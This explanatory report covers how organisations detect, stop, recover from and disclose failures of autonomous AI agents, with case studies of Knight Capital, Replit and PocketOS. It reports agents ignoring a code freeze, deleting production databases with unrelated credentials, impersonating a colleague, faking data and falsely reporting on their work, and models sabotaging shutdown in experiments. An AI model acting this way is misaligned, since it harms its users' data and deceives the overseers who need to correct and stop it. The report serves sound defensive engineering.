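# Failing safely with autonomous agents in organisations: stopping, recovery, reduced service and disclosure

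## What it means to fail safely

An AI agent is a language model and its surrounding software, which together choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps. A tool is anything the model can call, such as a database query, a shell command, a payment interface or an email account. The surrounding software, or harness, builds the text that the model reads, runs its tool calls, keeps its state and schedules checks. Organisations now let agents change databases, infrastructure, customer records and payments, often without a person approving each step. An organisation fails safely with an agent when it notices that the agent is misbehaving, stops it, undoes what it can, keeps essential services running and tells the people affected. Most of these ideas come from older fields, chiefly dependable computing and disaster planning, and they only partly fit agents.

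### What deployed agents may do

Software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls that customers' agents make through Anthropic's public interface, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for a few per cent at most. Counting deployed systems instead of tool calls gives a wider spread. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found agents in 26 fields, doing jobs such as processing insurance claims, assisting personnel departments and diagnosing outages.

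Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot, and these suggest that teams keep their agents under close control. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a human steps in, 68% put it at about ten or fewer, and 47% at fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance and left the agent to complete each stage. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams ran agents in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the real system. One team put a layer of restricted interfaces between the agent and its production tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions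 as its user, but reported that the agent could still get round them where tools and documents carried conflicting permissions.

These figures probably make the field look better than it is. Pan and colleagues think their survey respondents are likely to skew towards their own professional networks. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the researchers do not treat the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also closed in 2025, and agents have gained a good deal of autonomy since.

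Anthropic analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening. The data cover only one provider, and Anthropic used its own model to classify them. If this interpretation is right, failing safely increasingly depends on whether the person monitoring the agent can stop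 it in time and repair what it did.

Human approval is a weaker control than it looks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Most were comfortable granting narrow, low-risk access but wanted stricter limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that exceeded the agent's remit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control these guardrails.

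Approval rules can also vary by action. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents read freely and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They always need approval to submit a computing job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where an unnoticed change to a configuration file could loosen their own permissions.

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Directorate's accompanying notice advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to the software vendor TinyFish, the guidance's lead directive is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

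### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to fault, error and failure, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech, and engineers still use its definitions. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never become failures because they never reach the outside of the system. When an error does cause a component to deliver bad output, that output acts as a fault in whatever depends on the component, where it can cause further errors and failures.

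*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to a recorded run in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged in to the chat as an administrator. Instead of searching the directory for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

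The fault here is the decision to rename an account. It produced two errors, a false identity record in the chat system and an assumption in the agent's working notes that the question had reached Alex. The failure is the missing server. A supervisor who watches only for failures learns of the problem when the run ends, but watching for errors, for example with an alert on changes to user accounts, could have caught it within seconds.

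That gap between fault and failure seems to be typical. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the fault entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom followed much later. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, but agents acted on it in only seven. Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the bad state. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

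### Stopping, staying locked and carrying on with less

A fail-safe system does little harm when it fails, and people usually try to achieve this by making it stop. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fail-halt systems, which fail only by halting, from fail-safe systems, which have only minor failures, meaning that the harm is roughly equal to the benefit that correct service would have brought. Halting is therefore safe only where a halt is itself a minor failure.

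An agent that pays suppliers' invoices may lose its connection to the company's accounts. It stops safely if it completes or cancels the current payment before stopping, and staff pay the remaining invoices by hand a day later.

Failing secure is a different outcome, in which the system stays locked. For example, the electronic lock on a records room may stay shut when the power goes off. This prevents anyone from stealing the files, but it also keeps out everyone who needs them, including the technician whose wiring diagram is inside. An organisation does something similar when it responds to a misbehaving agent by revoking every credential at once, including those of its own repair staff.

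Graceful degradation means continuing with fewer functions or less autonomy after a part has failed. Suppose a help-desk agent begins to grant refunds it should refuse. The company removes the agent's refund tool, routes refund requests to staff, and lets the agent keep answering questions about delivery times. Avižienis and colleagues call this a degraded mode and include slow, limited and emergency service among its forms.

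Stopping an agent is sometimes the harmful choice. If an organisation halts its payroll agent on the afternoon before payday, it avoids misdirecting wages, but nobody gets paid. If someone halts an agent that is moving customer records after it has deleted the old copies but before it has written the new ones, the halt causes the damage. If an agent that watches for alarms overnight halts, nobody may notice, because it also sends nothing on a night without alarms. Wang and colleagues want safety and completion measured separately because stopping can preserve safety but block completion. Which outcome is least bad depends on what the agent is doing and who relies on it, and that is hard to work out for the first time while deciding whether to stop it.

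### From detection to disclosure

An organisation with a misbehaving agent has six jobs, roughly in this order. The first is to detect the misbehaviour, though detectors can raise false alarms or miss real failures. The second is to stop the agent, ideally with a kill switch, a control outside the agent that halts its actions at once. A circuit breaker does this automatically when errors pass a threshold. The third job is to limit the blast radius, the systems, data and people that one failure can affect, for instance by withdrawing the agent's credentials and isolating the machines it has touched.

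The organisation then has to restore what it can. A checkpoint is a saved copy of state, and rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state or version. Actions that can't be rolled back may still allow compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a charge. While engineers work, the organisation has to keep providing a reduced service, because customers still need it. It also has to disclose the incident to regulators where the law requires it, to the people affected, and often to the public in a post-incident report, a written account of what happened, why, whom it affected and what will change.

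Official guidance already includes the middle steps of this sequence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning to halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state.

### Measuring recovery

Recovery time is how long service takes to return. The recovery point is the last usable copy of the data, and the organisation loses whatever was recorded between that copy and the failure. Suppose the nightly backup runs at 2 a.m., an agent deletes a customer database at 3 p.m., and engineers restore the backup by 7 p.m. The recovery time is four hours, and the organisation loses thirteen hours of orders.

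Planners set a target for each quantity in advance. *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare in the United States, defines the recovery time objective as the longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the corresponding limit for data. CMS also lists a work recovery time, the most time staff need to verify that the system and its data are intact. Verification can take much longer after an agent's mistake, because a wrongly altered record is harder to notice than a deleted table. It may pass every automatic check, since those checks test whether an entry is well formed, not whether it is true.

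Availability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as readiness for correct service, combines how often a system fails with how long repair takes:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

An agent that fails often can be available more of the time than one that fails rarely, if it is repaired quickly enough. Availability is the mean time between failures (MTBF), counted here as the running time from one repair to the next failure, divided by the sum of MTBF and the mean time to repair (MTTR). An agent that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. One that fails every 100 hours and takes half an hour to repair has an availability of 100/100.5, or 99.5%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the second agent is down for about 44 hours and the first for about 87, even though the second fails ten times as often.

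The availability formula counts only hours, so fast recovery can make up for frequent failure. That works for many systems, but it leaves out permanent harm. Over the same year, the quick-to-repair agent fails about 87 times and the slow-to-repair agent about 9 times. If each failure sends one payment to a stranger who keeps it, the quick-to-repair agent, which is the more available one, loses nearly ten times as many payments. If the permanent harm from each failure is greater than the harm from about 33 minutes of downtime, the slow-to-repair agent is the better one to have, despite its lower availability. This assumes that every hour of downtime does equal harm and that every failure adds the same amount of permanent harm.

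Avižienis and colleagues define a system as being in outage when it delivers wrong results, even if it is still running. A monitor that checks only whether the system responds will record that time as available.

### Harm that repair does not reverse

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. In doing so, it removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. This kind of failure can happen while the booking system is running normally.

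Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them.

| Class | Effect on the world | Example | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file or querying a database | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, which deletion undoes | Run the inverse |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leaves an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee | Possible, always at some cost |
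| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or the cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment; deleting unique data that has no backup | Impossible in practice |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" in an unusual sense, for actions that change nothing. Programmers normally use it for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or repeatedly, such as switching a setting on.

They also separate two layers of state. Epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, which the operator can always roll back by cutting the context off at an earlier point. World state is what the agent's actions have changed outside it, which the operator can only partly roll back. In the Alex Turner run, cutting back the context would remove the agent's mistaken assumption that Alex had received the question, but the account would keep its false name and the wrong colleague would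 still have the message.

Even at the epistemic layer, restoring the agent's own state may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the same course. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about damage to the outside world.

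Zhai and colleagues use the four classes to argue that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". Once the agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, they argue, no better model or planner can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Sorting real actions correctly is harder, because the same kind of action can belong to different classes. Deleting a database, for example, is irreversible without a backup but close to reversible with a good one. Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action. The gym's staff may well have been able to put the customer back on the list by hand, though the agent could not.

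Zhai and colleagues propose the reversibility ratio, which is the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with twelve tools, nine of them in those classes, scores 0.75. The ratio is useful for comparing designs before anything runs, but it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one payment tool among ten scores 0.9 even if it makes payments all day.

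In Anthropic's sample of just under a million tool calls from actual use, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still roughly 8,000 calls. The example given is an email to a customer, though Zhai and colleagues would class a sent email as compensable. They suggest three practical remedies, all applied before a failure: adding a way to cancel to each outside service, building tools whose actions are reversible by default, and arranging the work so that irreversible steps come last.

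## Knight Capital, 2012: an automated trader that nobody could stop

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. In about 45 minutes the software traded more than 397 million shares by mistake, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and contained no language model. Like many of today's agents, though, it could act on an outside system without anyone approving each step, and its operator could not undo those actions.

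Knight Capital's 2012 failure is probably the best documented of its kind from before language-model agents, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it and published detailed findings in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem. The order does concentrate on the controls that Knight lacked and has little on what the staff believed as the morning went on, but it covers the software thoroughly.

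### Seven servers out of eight

Knight's router, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to trading venues. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything activated it. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of fault dormant.

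In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but this gave little protection because nobody checked the result. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to review the work.

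When orders for the new programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

### Warnings without a reader

Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. Between about 8:01 and the opening, orders meant for early trading caused an internal system to send 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening.

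Assigning someone to read warnings is only part of the remedy, because that person also has to interpret them correctly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, describes a 2014 gas leak that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas. Alarms signalled high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate.

Senior staff at Knight noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in the 33 Account, which held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring tool reported trades only after they had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate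 figures when trading volume was heavy.

### The cost of each minute

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million comes to about $10.2 million a minute. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, round it to $10 million. On the assumption that the loss grew at a constant rate, an earlier stop would have had these results:

| Stop after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
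| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | None |

The true rate of loss was almost certainly uneven. Knight's attempted repair sent more orders to the defective code partway through, so the early minutes may have cost less than the average. Knight also took its loss when it disposed of the unwanted shares, and a small position is usually cheaper per share to unwind than a huge one. Both points suggest that stopping early would have saved more than the table implies.

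Stopping the system mattered because Knight could not undo most of its trades. According to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), an advocacy group's commentary on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Knight wanted to cancel many of them, but the SEC held to rules that prevented most cancellations. Knight therefore had to offset them with new trades, at a loss. Other investors had already traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

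Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, the Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rival firm Getco helped rescue Knight and merged with it in 2013.

### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. The new code was a natural suspect on its first day of use, and in one attempted repair the team uninstalled it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers were left running the old version, which still contained Power Peg, while incoming orders still carried the flag. This combination was already causing the failure on the eighth server.

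If the router spread orders evenly across its servers, the share of orders reaching defective code rose from one in eight to all. The SEC does not give the time of the attempt, so its contribution to the loss is unknown.

The old version had seemed safe in July because nothing was activating Power Peg. Its safety depended on the incoming orders as well as the code, but Knight rolled back only the code. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by restoring an earlier prompt or memory while the tools and data around the agent stay changed.

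A rollback changes a live system, and choosing the right version to return to requires some idea of the cause. Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. If it had done that first, the mistaken rollback would only have delayed the team, and they could have tested it on a single server. Reverting before knowing the cause makes sense only when the system can no longer do harm, or when the operator has good evidence that the earlier version is safe with current inputs.

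### What a kill switch needs

Knight had already set certain strategies in one of its trading groups to shut down automatically if they exceeded limits on profit and loss. The router had no such control, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned.

A kill switch has to be independent of the system it stops. For Knight, that could have been a separate gate between the router and the exchanges that could refuse orders whatever the router did. The gate would also have needed its own measurements, because a monitor that slows down under heavy trading is least reliable when excessive trading is the problem. Perez describes how chemical plants use a separate safety system of sensors, control logic and shutdown valves to bring the process to a safe state. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. Even this layer can fail if outsiders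 can alter it. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers.

The switch also needs a limit that triggers it automatically, because people are too slow and often reluctant to act. Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to a flight-safety study that Perez cites. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, and the eventual loss on that first $2 million would have been about $140,000. A limit a hundred times higher would have tripped after about 80 seconds, at a loss of roughly $14 million. Such a limit has to count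 outstanding orders as well as completed trades, which Knight's position limits did not do.

Automatic limits miss some failures, so a named person must have the authority to stop the system without first proving what is wrong. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A needless halt would have left many customers' orders unfilled, because Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, and its router about one per cent. Allspaw (2019), who is sharply critical of the SEC's account, discusses the case in terms of sacrifice decisions, in which people give up something valuable to prevent a worse loss. He contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted trading during a fault in 2015. California's rules for oil refineries divide the authority usefully by letting any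 employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

People also need to rehearse the stop. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people use a control more readily if they have already thought about using it. Rehearsals also carry risks. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of Knight's trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

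### Limits before the order leaves

The law already required limits of this kind. The SEC adopted *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* in 2010, and its main requirements were in force well before the accident. The rule requires brokers to reject certain orders before they reach the market, but lets each firm set appropriate thresholds. The last column of the table lists suggested comparable limits for agents.

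| Orders a broker must block | Knight's position on 1 August | A comparable limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the whole firm | No firm-wide threshold that could block orders automatically | A daily ceiling on refunds across all agents |
| Orders outside price or size limits, singly or over a short period | A price limit that did not cover orders for the opening auction | A cap on records changed per call and per minute |
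| Orders that appear to be duplicates | No check of orders leaving the router against orders entering it | Refusal of a second payment on the same invoice |

Brokers must also block orders that break other trading rules, restrict access to authorised people, and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. They must keep the financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control", so they cannot let customers control the limits on their own trading. The equivalent for an agent is to enforce limits outside the prompt and any code or settings the agent can edit.

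Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After the $7.5 million loss, Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The rule also requires an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, but its wording was defective. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

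### How far the comparison with agents goes

The parts of the Knight case that concern the surrounding system apply well to agents. Agents also act faster than people can check, and an organisation may leave an old tool or credential within an agent's reach long after anyone needs it, much as Knight left Power Peg on its servers. Comparing what goes in with what comes out works for agents too. If customers have made 40 valid refund requests and an agent has issued 900 refunds, those two counts are enough to justify stopping the agent.

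An agent's failure may unfold differently from Knight's. Power Peg repeated one error millions of times, which is the easiest pattern for a rate limit or a duplicate check to catch. An agent may change its approach after a refusal, perhaps by using a different tool to reach the same end. It may also do its damage in one action. A limit of 100 database commands a minute would not stop a single command that deletes the database. Knight could measure its exposure in dollars, but an agent's deletions, emails and permission changes have no common unit. An organisation therefore needs separate limits for each and outright bans on some.

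An agent might resist being stopped, which Knight's router could not do. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a more realistic benchmark. Agents can also stop too readily. One shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Both problems are reasons to keep the off switch outside the agent and to verify who is using it. Because a model acts only through its harness, revoking a credential or cutting a connection works whatever the model outputs.

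Organisations may often lack such a switch. In reports of AI incidents, Perez found 35 involving autonomous systems where a stop was possible in principle but absent. In 30 of them, the technical means to stop the system was missing. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. Two language models classified the incidents, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60% of the time before Perez resolved the differences.

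Knight could have stopped its trading by disconnecting one router from the market. Stopping an agent may not be enough, because tasks it scheduled, other agents it started and instructions it sent to outside services can continue after it stops. Before anything goes wrong, its operator needs a list of the places where this work could continue and a way to halt it in each one.

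## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Knight Capital's losses grew by the minute, so a faster stop would have saved most of the money. Two companies that lost databases to coding agents, in July 2025 and April 2026, had no chance to limit the damage this way, because each agent had finished before anyone noticed. Recovery then depended on whether a usable copy of the data existed and whether the people who needed it knew that. A copy existed in both cases, but the customer at first had reason to think otherwise.

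Most of the evidence comes from the people involved. Some details come from only one party, and a few come only from text that the agent generated after the event.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. In July 2025 he was building an app for its members with Replit's agent, which writes and hosts software from a customer's description. He posted about the project every day. By 17 July, the eighth day, he was complaining that the agent concealed bugs with fake data and false reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

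Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway, and according to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent then deleted the database, probably on 17 July. Lemkin's posts of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), place the deletion at the end of the previous day. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives 18 July, the day Lemkin made it public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data, the data behind the live app.

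Other details have weaker support. The usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, first appeared in the agent's own output, though SaaStr later repeated them. The name of the command, a database "push", also comes from that output. A push changes a database's tables to match the structure described in the code and can destroy their contents.

According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent at first reported only that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it. When questioned, it admitted deleting the database, but it also falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 18 July he posted that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering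 database changes. Masad's explanation was that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

After Lemkin had recovered the data, Hackaday still repeated the false claim that Replit had no rollback features and reported that he had lost everything. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which fits Lemkin's own posts if "manually" means that he ran the rollback himself.

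### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud host.

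The company's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage like a disk. It needed an API token, a string of characters that gives any program holding it access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway one request, and nine seconds later the production volume and its backups were gone.

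Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed the request, the token and the immediate deletion. Crane's account is the only source for the credential mismatch, the nine seconds and the harm to customers.

Crane wrote that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. The newest copy of the database he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, PocketOS's clients had no record of the people who came to collect cars. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment provider was still billing some newer clients who were missing from the database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

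On Sunday 26 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. He and Cooper both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact with each other (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back.

Crane and Abdelwahab differ on what happened to the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that they were on the volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He did not specify which copy Railway used. Either way, a single request cut off Crane's access to the data and every recent copy that weekend.

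### Recovery time and recovery point

| Measure | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Probably 17 July 2025 | Afternoon of 24 April 2026 |
| Service back | By 18 July | Within about 30 hours, on old data |
| Full data back | By 18 July | 26 April, about two days after the deletion |
| Recovery point at first | Last checkpoint, time unpublished | About three months before the deletion |
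| Recovery point in the end | Last checkpoint | At or near the deletion, if Railway is right |

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage. But Crane's 30-hour figure covers the time from the deletion to his post, and by then his clients were already working with the old copy. Nobody has published when service returned.

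Full recovery took between 30 and 60 hours if the deletion happened after noon on Friday and Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane posted on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, so it happened no later than about 6 p.m. on Friday. The copy of Crane's announcement of the recovery in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is dated 27 April, probably because it was already Monday in Europe, which suggests that recovery took closer to 60 hours.

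Restoring the data took half an hour, or 1% of a 50-hour total. The rest was spent finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. It is unclear when Cooper learned of the problem, because Crane's post quotes an early reply from him but also complains that he had not responded publicly.

Railway offered daily backups, according to Railway's *Backups*, so one surviving daily copy that Crane could access would have cut the initial loss from about 90 days of data to one day at most. Clients had presumably entered new bookings in the old copy over the weekend, so someone probably had to merge these with the recovered data after the full restoration.

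Lemkin's posts about Replit record events by day, not by hour, so the recovery time can only be narrowed down to about a day at most. Replit saves checkpoints automatically while its agent works, so he is unlikely to have lost more than a few hours' data. A rollback on Replit also returns the code and the agent's conversation to the checkpoint, so Lemkin may have lost some of that day's work as well.

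False information delayed Lemkin's recovery. Crane was delayed because the dashboard showed no backups and his hosting provider had no answer for him. A company that has practised restoring its data knows before an outage where its copies are and who can access them.

### Limiting what a token can do

A limit on a token takes effect before any deletion starts. The service checks each request against what the token permits and refuses everything else, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The limit can restrict the token to one project or environment, such as staging, or to certain operations, such as adding a domain.

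Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no limits of either kind. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, one project or one environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

Both have a point. A token restricted to staging would have blocked the PocketOS agent's request. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token restricted to production could still have deleted the production volume. A token restricted to domain operations would have blocked the request in either case. Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token with that restriction, only permissions that a user can grant to an outside app.

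The Replit agent used the database access that Replit had given it for its work, not a stray credential. A read-only connection during the freeze would have stopped the incident, because the database would have rejected the push command.

A token's lifetime also matters. PocketOS's token was long-lived and stayed on disk after the job it was created for had finished. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens after the user signs in through a browser and picks which projects to share, so there is much less usable access for a later agent to find.

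### Separating development from production

At the time, Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which SaaStr admitted it had not realised. Developers routinely wipe and rebuild test data, so the agent's command would have been unremarkable on a test copy. With separate databases, the same command would have emptied only the test copy.

PocketOS did have separate environments. Its agent was working in staging, but a token on the same machine also gave access to production. Separation therefore fails if anything the agent can reach gives access to production, including forgotten files. One way to check is to search the agent's environment for credentials and try each one on production with a harmless read request.

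### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup can't prevent a deletion, and it helps with recovery only if it survives the failure. Storing it in another building protects it from a fire, but not from a token that can delete both the original and the backup. The backup therefore needs separate credentials as well as a separate location. In a common arrangement, the production system can add new backups but can't alter or delete old ones.

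Crane also discussed his post on the forum Hacker News, under the username jeremyccrane, in the thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One commenter advised keeping a second backup with another provider, where no credential used on a server or in automation can delete it. Others cited the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy off site. Crane answered that he had trusted the backups of a widely used infrastructure company.

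A daily copy outside Railway would have limited PocketOS's initial loss to a day of bookings at most, and Crane could have restored it on Friday without waiting for anyone. Railway's disaster backups were stored elsewhere and survived, but only Railway's staff could use them. Replit's checkpoints already served this purpose because the agent's command had not touched them.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data when it receives a deletion request but erases it only after a waiting period. Anyone who notices in time can cancel the deletion. In Zhai and colleagues' classification, the delay changes deletion from an irreversible action to a reversible one until the waiting period ends.

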